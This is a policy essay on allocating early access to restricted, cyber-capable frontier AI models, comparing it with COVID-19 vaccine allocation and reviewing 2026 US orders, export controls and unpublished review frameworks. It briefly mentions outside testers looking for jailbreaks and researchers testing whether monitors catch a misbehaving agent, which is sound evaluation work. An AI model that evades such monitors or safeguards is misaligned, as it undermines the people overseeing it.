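Lambert went further in early October, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. "Black October", a wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, followed a few weeks later. Lambert largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for a long and expensive period of repairs.

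Black October is weak evidence for either side, because a surge in announced flaws could mean that attackers are finding more of them or that defenders are scanning their own code and publishing fixes. Counts of successful attacks would be more useful.

A larger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what would have happened in April is that Glasswing partners had already spent about 20 weeks fixing browsers, operating systems and network equipment when its weights came out. If little harm followed, the head start may be part of the reason. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool before any of those repairs were made.

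Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that tools that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are plausible because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an emergency, and most hospitals do not.

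Restricting access to Mythos Preview probably helped hospitals and water utilities in the spring, since they could have done little with the model themselves and benefited from other people's patches. The restriction is much harder to justify for a software company that could have kept the model secure and repaired its own code but did not get access until after GLM-5.3 was public, because the company and its customers lost their whole head start.

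## Who is left waiting?

Waiting for a restricted AI model harms an organisation most when it depends on software that nobody with access will fix. A small hospital in Ohio and a ministry in Kenya both benefit when Mozilla repairs Firefox, but those repairs do not fix weaknesses in a records system that a local contractor wrote. In 2026 the groups left waiting included foreign governments, small operators of essential services, firms competing with the early users, and researchers who study whether the models are safe.

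### How countries shared vaccines

COVAX was an international scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines and sharing them between countries. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, set it up in 2020 with the World Health Organization and CEPI. Donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer economies, and richer members paid for their own. COVAX first aimed to give each country enough vaccine for 20% of its population, starting with health workers and the people most likely to die. It would distribute doses in proportion to population until every country reached 20%, and would consider which countries needed more only after that.

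COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. It had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich governments had bought much of the early supply directly from the manufacturers, and in March 2021 India held back exports from the factory that COVAX relied on most.

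Emanuel and colleagues (2020), in *An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation*, had already objected to the 20% rule because it treats countries in very different situations as if they were alike. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, ranks countries by how much harm each dose would prevent there. It has three phases:

1. Prevent early deaths. Planners compare countries by the years of life each dose would save, so a death at 30 counts for more than a death at 80.
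2. Reduce serious economic and social harm, such as people falling into poverty.
3. Restore normal life, starting with the countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

Suppose two countries with 10 million people each are sharing 2 million doses. In the country with a severe outbreak, the first million doses would save 20,000 years of life and the second million 15,000. In the other, where the virus is under control, a million doses would save 4,000. Equal shares would save 24,000 years, while sending everything to the first country would save 35,000. But the second country would get nothing for now, and its government would have to trust somebody else's estimate. The 20% rule is much easier to agree on because it needs only a population count.

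Emanuel and colleagues accepted that a government may put its own residents first, within limits. They thought that once a country had enough vaccine to stop its epidemic from growing, it should let further doses go where they would prevent more harm.

### How access to Mythos spread abroad

All eleven of Project Glasswing's launch partners were based in the United States. Access for everyone else came in steps, and the US government reversed one of them:

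| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, in more than 15 countries |
| June 12 | The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | The government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
| July | The government dropped its licensing requirement |
| September 10 | The European Union confirmed that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 |

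The June 12 order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security institute RUSI. Anthropic could not easily comply for only some customers, so it suspended access for everyone. Two weeks later, more than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5. The headline of The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes them as American.

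ENISA reportedly joined Glasswing in early June and then lost its access after the US order, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview.

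The delay may have harmed ENISA less than one would expect from those dates, because it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). A government that depended only on Anthropic would have been worse off.

Anthropic argued in June that most of its new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. This is a good defence where the partner makes something that many countries use, such as telephone network equipment, but a weak one where a country's tax office runs on software written by its own staff.

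Governments and companies outside the United States have been looking for alternatives. RUSI describes a European Commission package on "technological sovereignty" that includes a proposal to build more of the infrastructure frontier AI needs. It also describes a group of British firms, including BAE Systems, that plans to design a frontier model for Britain. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI thinks the June order strengthened the case for these plans by showing that an ally can lose access to a model overnight, though not all of them were responses to the order.

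A new national model will take a long time to build and will do nothing about the flaws attackers can find now. Open-weight models are available immediately, and nobody can withdraw them, but a country that relies on them gets its best tools at the same time as criminals.

Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. If the companies broke the guarantee, their data centres would lose power. Leicht admits that the US government could still try to block access, though its own technology firms would then lobby angrily against it. The bargain resembles the direct deals that rich governments made with vaccine manufacturers. It could work for a country with spare power and money, but a poor country would be left waiting, much as poor countries were for vaccines under COVAX.

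### Which rule would suit AI access?

The Fair Priority Model is the better guide to direct access, although Emanuel and colleagues wrote about vaccines and applying it to AI is an inference. Giving every country the same share of users would make sense only if each user protected roughly the same number of people at home, as each vaccine dose did. A team that repairs a widely used router protects people in a hundred countries, and it matters very little which of them the team works in.

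A weakness of ranking by harm averted, though, is that somebody has to estimate the harm. A country that keeps poor records of cyberattacks would look safe and drop down the list, much as Stanford's medical residents did when the vaccine formula had no location for them.

An equal minimum for every country would limit the damage from such mistakes. An AI company could provide this without giving direct access to the model, by offering each country's national cybersecurity team a fixed number of scans of software such as that used by its hospitals, elections and tax system. The company would send back the flaws with suggested fixes. It would still have to check that the team owned the software or had permission to test it, since a list of flaws in a neighbour's systems could be used to attack them.

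The case for putting a country's own residents first is also weaker for AI than it was for vaccines, because giving ENISA access to Mythos 5 takes almost nothing from an American hospital. Giving some recipients access may be dangerous, but a rule that covers every foreign national is a poor measure of that danger because it treats a European cybersecurity agency like a hostile army's hackers.

COVAX members had a formal claim to doses but no control over the factories. Similarly, foreign members of Glasswing had formal access to a model that another government could switch off. A company can at least give foreign partners their results as they go along.

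### Hospitals, community banks and utilities

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make it easier for small operators to get cybersecurity tools and services. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools could include, "where appropriate", covered frontier models, the government's term for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

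This is a fairly weak promise. The order creates no right a hospital could enforce in court, and it depends on money Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the government would pay for expanded tools for states and local authorities.

CISA's early work under the order mainly served the federal government. On June 10, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to repair their most dangerous flaws quickly and leave minor ones for later. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised that federal partners would have access to an AI platform within days, according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026).

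Help for everyone else has come more slowly, mostly through programs with other names. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to send warnings and fixes to government bodies and private operators (American Hospital Association, *White House announces Gold Eagle initiative to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*). In late October it announced Project Lifeline 250, which offers free cybersecurity assistance to hospitals in South Carolina and copies an earlier effort for water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). The six-month pilot includes free hardware, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Cybersecurity for Rural Healthcare Facilities*.

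These programmes supply information, equipment and other people's labour, not direct use of a frontier model. That is probably the right kind of help for most small hospitals. However, a programme that covers one state for six months is very small, and CISA is poorly placed to extend it. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has begun a yearlong review of its services while it rebuilds after staff cuts. CISA was also missing from the public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

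An earlier programme for rural hospitals shows how slowly such help can spread. In June 2024 Microsoft and Google offered them free or heavily discounted security products, assessments and training. About three months later, fewer than a quarter were using the offers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House’s free cyber* (2024). After about 18 months, more than 700 had joined Microsoft's part of the programme (Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative*). That is roughly a third of the country's 2,000 or so rural hospitals.

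However generous, a programme that takes 18 months to enrol a third of hospitals is too slow for a head start of about 20 weeks. Enrolment therefore has to begin before the dangerous model exists, so that a hospital already has a contract and a contact person when the first scan results arrive.

Rural hospitals are short of security staff as well as money. They struggle to match the pay that specialists can get elsewhere, and when one leaves, the rest have to cover the work. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that governments offer grants, training and technical help, and also provide some defensive services directly, as CISA already does by scanning other organisations' systems. Direct services require the least work from hospitals, but CISA needs staff to run them.

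Many community banks buy their main banking software from a few large suppliers and write very little themselves, so giving the suppliers early access would probably protect a small bank better than giving access to the bank. The June order came about a month and a half after the heads of several big banks had met Anthropic executives, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, and JPMorganChase was already in Glasswing. That gave the large banks a real advantage in checking their own code and looks unfair to small ones.

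The order does not name volunteer software maintainers, and most of them could not apply for a Mythos model until October. A maintainer with early access could at least have chosen where to look for flaws first and asked the model to write a patch for each one, instead of waiting for other people's reports. But paid help with repairs would have helped more than the model for a maintainer with a full-time job and two free evenings a week.

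### Competitors

Early access can favour large companies. A security start-up sells its ability to find flaws, so it may lose customers if a bigger rival can use a much better tool for half a year. Leicht expects most start-ups to reach frontier models only through approved vendors' products, except for a few that can afford the lawyers and lobbyists needed to get on the list.

AI developers face a similar problem with the government. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release and showed it to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Large developers that have read it can plan their release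 dates and hire the right people, while small developers have to guess what it contains.

The government has a reason to keep part of such a framework secret, because if it published the exact test that makes a model "covered", a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the procedure, such as whom to contact, how long a review takes and how to object to a decision. RUSI makes a similar complaint about access tiers generally. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it.

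The large firms in Glasswing maintain software that billions of people use, so favouring incumbents is not always the aim. The obvious argument for a short list is that fewer users are easier to check. A security team can know 50 organisations well and phone each one when something looks odd. Each extra member also adds to the risk of a leak.

That defence is sound, but it is a better argument for limiting the number of users than for favouring big companies. Suppose an AI company could admit either 50 large firms with 1,000 users each or 200 small ones with 10 users each (invented numbers). The large firms would bring in 50,000 people, compared with 2,000 from the small ones. Small firms are not automatically safer, because vetting 200 of them takes more work and some will have poor security. But a start-up that has two certified testers, uses physical security keys to log in and accepts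 full monitoring may be easier to watch than one department of a multinational. Anthropic's newer tiers already limit the number of users at each organisation, which makes it more practical to admit small firms.

### Outside safety researchers

AI safety researchers usually cannot study a model without using it, so a priority scheme for AI has to decide when they get access. Vaccine committees did not have to make that decision for researchers, because a scientist can study a vaccine without being vaccinated early.

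Outside researchers want access for two purposes, and companies often provide for only one. Some test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, usually for a short time before release. Others want to use the strongest model as a research assistant, as the developer's own staff do. METR, a group that tests frontier models, says OpenAI let it test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. That access helped METR judge the model, but it did not give METR's staff the same help with their everyday work that OpenAI's employees have.

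Testers have the stronger claim. RUSI argues that they will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, because jailbreaks will be harder to find. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but RUSI complains that the code never defines the term. Some security researchers do not even know what kind of access they have been given. This seriously undermines their test results, because a model that refuses to write an attack may be unable to write one or may have its safeguards on.

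The argument for everyday use is more speculative. AI now does a growing share of research, so a company whose staff have a stronger model for several months can pull ahead of everyone outside. If outside researchers have only an older version, they will take longer to check the company's claims, and work on making models safe may fall behind work on making them powerful. Much depends on how much better the new model is, since a few weeks' wait for a slightly better one does not matter much.

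Safeguards can hinder researchers even after a public release. A researcher testing whether a monitoring system would catch a misbehaving AI agent may need the agent to attempt a simulated break-in, which public models often refuse to do. The companies' main access programmes cover security work and the life sciences, so it is unclear where such a researcher should apply, although Anthropic's June plans for Glasswing included safety testers.

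Fewer users are easier to check, which is a reason for caution here too, because a version without safeguards is the most dangerous one to leak. But there are few such researchers compared with the people who already have access. To use invented numbers again, if 2,000 employees can use an unreleased model, adding 100 outside researchers increases the number of users by 5%. Even if each researcher were three times as likely as an employee to leak it, the total risk would rise by only about 15%. A company could reduce the added risk by having the researchers work on company computers, under the same monitoring as its staff.

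## Who sets the order now?

In December 2026 AI companies still ran the programmes that admit users to restricted models, but they no longer decided alone who got access first. The US government had cut off all of Anthropic's customers from two models, asked OpenAI to limit a third, and helped review applications for Anthropic's least restricted tier. Its role may go further, but how far is hard to establish because the White House has not published its framework for reviewing new models, and most accounts of it come from unnamed sources.

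### April and May

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself in April. Its warnings about Mythos then helped bring the government in, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks is one of several Trump allies who blame Anthropic for the extra scrutiny, so the wording may be his rather than Amodei's.

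By May 1, officials were shaping policy on who gets the most advanced systems, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second concern is about scarcity, much as with vaccine doses. Anthropic still expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations on June 2.

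Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. Talks over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified work had broken down earlier in the year, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it usually does only to foreign adversaries. This makes the later restrictions harder to interpret, because officials had reasons unrelated to Mythos to be tough on Anthropic.

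### Executive Order 14409

The White House order of June 2, Executive Order 14409, created the first formal process for choosing early users together. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
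3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that get the model early

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the executive order covers a model, after consulting other officials and using a classified test of cyber skills. A model that was dangerous only in biology would therefore not be covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, contrasts the classified test with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act.

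The order gives only a broad purpose for early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A cloud company and a water utility could both qualify on those grounds, and the text does not rank one above the other.

The order's 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets access first, chosen partners second and the public last. The order leaves the conditions of use to the framework, so its text doesn't make clear whether officials may only test a model or may also use it to repair federal systems.

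A month at the front of the queue could cost the partners a good part of their head start. Mythos Preview's first users had about 20 weeks before a comparable open model appeared. If the government had used a full 30 days first, they would have had less than 16. A group that needs 12 weeks for vetting, scanning and repairs would then have to begin within about four weeks of the partners' launch, instead of eight. (This is an illustration, and the loss would be smaller if the government's review overlapped with tests the company was running anyway.)

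The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a requirement for a licence or advance clearance. Cooley's lawyers take this to mean that developers are free to stay out. But the disclaimer covers only that section and does not limit what the government may do under other laws.

### Restrictions in June and July

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls are rules on which technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and in this case they led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to a limited group, and on the same day OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The limits lasted for different periods:

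| Model | Limit began | Who had access at first | When the limit eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | No customers | June 26 for an approved group; the government dropped its licensing requirement in July |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | No customers | After June 26; back in use by August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | About 20 customers | Cleared for a broad launch by July 8 |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. The controls certainly went against the order's spirit, but strictly speaking, its promise not to create licences under one section is compatible with restrictions under export law.

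Fable 5, the public version, came back after the more powerful one despite its cyber safeguards, and was still offline on June 26. This may be because Anthropic could check the nationality and security of about a hundred organisations much more easily than those of every Fable customer. That is an inference, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that the original restriction was necessary. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action against Fable had a factual basis.

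OpenAI's case was different because the company agreed to the limit. Its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, describes a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model. Sharing a list of names is different from asking for permission, but the difference may be small in practice, since a company that has just limited a launch at the government's request is unlikely to keep a customer if officials object.

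OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but might have unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that OpenAI had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one, so the request seems to have changed the outcome. OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

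It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. The Center for American Progress argues that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic and would have taken the hint. The two events were only two weeks apart, which fits that account, but no published document contains a threat. OpenAI may also have decided that good relations with the government were worth a 12-day delay.

### Gold Eagle

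In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that sends out warnings and fixes for software flaws. Executive Order 14409 had told the Treasury to set up such a body with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its listed duties are to:

- coordinate the scanning of software, so that several teams do not search the same code
- find flaws and confirm that they are real
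- decide which repairs come first, and help to distribute the patches

Choosing who may use a frontier model is not on the list. The order puts that choice in the separate framework with developers.

CNBC nevertheless reported on July 17 that the administration had begun dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story, cites two people familiar with the matter. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle would be a central government body with authority to decide which partners get access to new models.

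The White House disputed this account. An official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House also called participation voluntary.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was talking about whether a company may release a model, while CNBC's sources were talking about who may use it early. But the denial does not fit easily with the GPT-5.6 launch, since Axios had reported nine days before CNBC's story that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

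Constantin's article goes as far as saying that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists "now require government approval". Her article and Quartz's both rely on the CNBC report, so the three are one piece of evidence from a few unnamed people. That evidence deserves some weight, because CNBC's sources were describing a change as it was happening and the events of June support their account. But it cannot show whether officials went on to approve every partner, objected to a few, or only received the lists.

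The companies' rules from the autumn suggest a more limited role for the government. Anthropic reviews its highest tier jointly with the government, so a volunteer who maintains an open-source program seems to deal mainly with a company, while a team that tests power grids also deals with the government.

OpenAI's plan for releasing GPT-6 Astra, announced at the start of September, also looked like a company decision. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber functions to trusted testers. OpenAI said it was doing this because Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity.

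### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Fortune (2026) reported. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The June order does not require publication.

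What is publicly known about the contents comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The published order and their account cover different ground:

| Matter | Published order | Unnamed sources on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those whose cyber skills pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
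| Open models | No exemption mentioned | Excluded |
| Who reviews | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Security during review | Protection against leaks, insiders and theft of intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen by the developer together with the government | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

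The reported definition may be wider than the one in the order, because a "national security risk" could include help with biological weapons. The sources said the framework doesn't clearly define that term or "state-of-the-art". A developer whose model is slightly behind the leaders would have to ask the government whether the model counts. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

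Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That should make the test more accurate, since an early version might be weaker than the finished one. It also leaves less time to change the release plans if the review finds a danger, and by then the company may have promised the model to particular partners.

The exclusion of open models is somewhat better supported than the other details because *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it, although its sources and Axios' may overlap. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

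If an American company planned to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the framework would, under the reported rule, provide neither government review nor early access for defenders. Unless the company made its own arrangements, everyone, including criminals, would get the model on the same day. Open-weight models would skip the first phase that closed models go through, even though a company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

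There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Officials cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded, and a Chinese developer such as Z.ai would have little reason to join an American scheme. Those are good reasons not to regulate open models after release, but they don't explain why defenders should get no early access beforehand. An American developer could hold back the weights for two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and let software maintainers run the model first. (This suggestion is an inference, and the White House has given no public reason for the exclusion.)

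### Becoming a trusted partner

By September companies were keen to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but also reports that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. In August, Fortune had noted that the public and much of the industry did not know who the partners were.

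Anthropic's Red Team Access has public criteria, but a maker of pump controllers that wants a covered model before general release has no public criteria or list to check. The company cannot tell whether officials rejected it, forgot it or never considered companies of its kind.

On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. That was still true in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists among the unanswered questions which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

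The last of these questions matters a lot to allies. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 in September, so foreign public bodies can get restricted models at least sometimes. But an agency in another country has no published rule to cite if its request fails.

### New promises and a new task force

Companies and the government have since made further public agreements. On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

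Auditors may find out whether a company's safeguards work, which would help decide when a model is ready for wider use, but they do not decide whether a hospital supplier should get it before a bank.

Control inside the government may also be moving towards the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This bears only indirectly on early access, because the June order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA director, not the Commerce Department.

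### The cryptography findings

In a joint statement that Anthropic published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords and payments secret as they travel between computers. The companies were not offering this advance to any outside group.

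News of the weaknesses spread in stages:

1. The companies reported them to the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.
2. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
3. On December 2 the NSA told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems now in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer cryptography.
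4. On December 3 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.
5. On December 5 the companies identified themselves as the source.

The public still does not know which algorithms are affected. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to prevent the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

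Secrecy makes more sense here than it would for an ordinary software flaw. A browser maker has to know where a flaw is before it can fix the code, which is why Mozilla needed early access to Mythos Preview. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies' statement explains that those standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A bank can make the switch without ever seeing the findings, while an attacker would learn a lot from them. (The comparison with Mozilla is an inference.)

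Anthropic handled another discovery that week very differently. On November 30 it published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on the post-quantum standards themselves. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Publishing it let other experts examine it at little risk. But two announcements about different weaknesses within three days confused people, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

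Withholding the details makes it harder for defenders with limited budgets to decide what to fix first. A hospital may have an old scanner, a payroll system and a patient database, each using different cryptography. If its engineers knew which algorithms were weak, they could replace the most exposed system first. Without that information, they have to follow general advice and may spend the first year on the wrong system.

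Those who know about the findings have also set different timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The NCSC has kept its target for British organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

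The gap does not necessarily mean that the companies know of a worse threat. They have many engineers and are obvious targets for foreign intelligence services, whereas the British date has to be realistic for organisations with much older equipment. Much of the public is better protected than these dates suggest, since about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The companies say in their statement that they reported to the government promptly, but without the dates of discovery nobody else can check how long they waited. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery is real. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, it referred the questions to the NSA.

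## Who should set the order?

The arguments support splitting the decision. An independent panel would publish an order of priority groups in advance, AI companies would apply it to their applicants, and the government could interrupt access only briefly and subject to court review. None of them is a good choice to run the process alone. A company has a commercial interest in who gets its model, and a president can use access to reward allies. A panel of experts is easier to trust, but a politician can quickly take one over, as happened recently with the American vaccine committee.

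### How the vaccine committees worked

In the United States, ACIP recommended an order for COVID-19 vaccines, which the director of the CDC could adopt or reject, and each state then wrote its own list. In Britain, the JCVI recommended an order and ministers decided whether to follow it.

In 2020 ACIP had 15 voting members, whom the health secretary chose for overlapping terms of up to four years, according to CDC's *ACIP Charter* (2020). They had to be experts on vaccines or public health, and the committee had to include someone who understood consumers' views. About 30 outside groups, including doctors' associations and a trade body for drug makers, had representatives who could not vote. Small work groups reviewed the evidence and drafted recommendations, which the full committee debated and voted on in public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee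 on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2025). AVAC (2025), a coalition that promotes adult vaccination, says voting members had to disclose conflicts of interest at the start of their term and at every meeting.

The government kept some control over all this. A CDC official called ACIP's meetings, approved the agendas and could end a meeting early.

The JCVI fills its places by open competition, with advertisements, a shortlist and interviews, under its *Code of Practice* (2013). Members serve as individuals and do not represent an employer or interest group. The committee normally includes at least one lay member.

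Lim (2024), in *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation has stricter rules for closer conflicts of interest. A member who has recently taken money connected with the vaccine under discussion must leave the room and cannot vote. If the vaccine's maker paid the member for work on a different product, the member can join the discussion but cannot vote. The rules are looser still when the money went to the member's university department.

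The JCVI applied these rules before its first meeting on COVID-19. Its chair, Andrew Pollard, was helping to develop the AstraZeneca vaccine, so on May 6, 2020 he agreed to step aside from discussions of the disease, and Lim took over as chair for that subject. The meeting took place the next day. The government had asked for advice only in late April, and the first doses were seven months away.

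A panel on AI access would need graded rules like these. Many people who understand AI security work for a developer, use a developer's free credits or want access themselves, so a ban on every connection might leave few experts to choose from. (This is an inference.)

Lim says he never spoke directly with the health secretary about how the JCVI formed its advice, though he gave updates at about a dozen of the secretary's online meetings. Since 2009 the health secretary has had a legal duty to carry out certain JCVI recommendations for England, as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies only if the recommendation answers a question the secretary asked and the committee has shown that the programme is cost-effective. It probably did not cover the COVID-19 priority groups, because the JCVI uses "recommendation" for cases under the duty and published its priority list as "advice".

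### Public reasons and a way to appeal

People can study the same evidence and still disagree about whether a teacher should come before a pensioner. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin looked at how American health insurers decided which treatments to pay for. They argued that people who cannot agree on a ranking may still agree on a fair way to reach one. Their approach, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

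- **Publicity:** the decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the shared goal.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it if new evidence or arguments justify that.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

Suppose an AI company makes a manufacturer of pump controllers wait for a restricted model. Under these conditions, the manufacturer could look up where equipment makers stand in the order and why. The AI company could cite the manufacturer's lack of engineers to fix what it finds as a relevant reason, but not the fact that the manufacturer's competitor is the AI company's biggest customer. If the manufacturer then hired ten engineers, it could ask for a new decision, and an outside body could step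 in if the AI company ignored the request.

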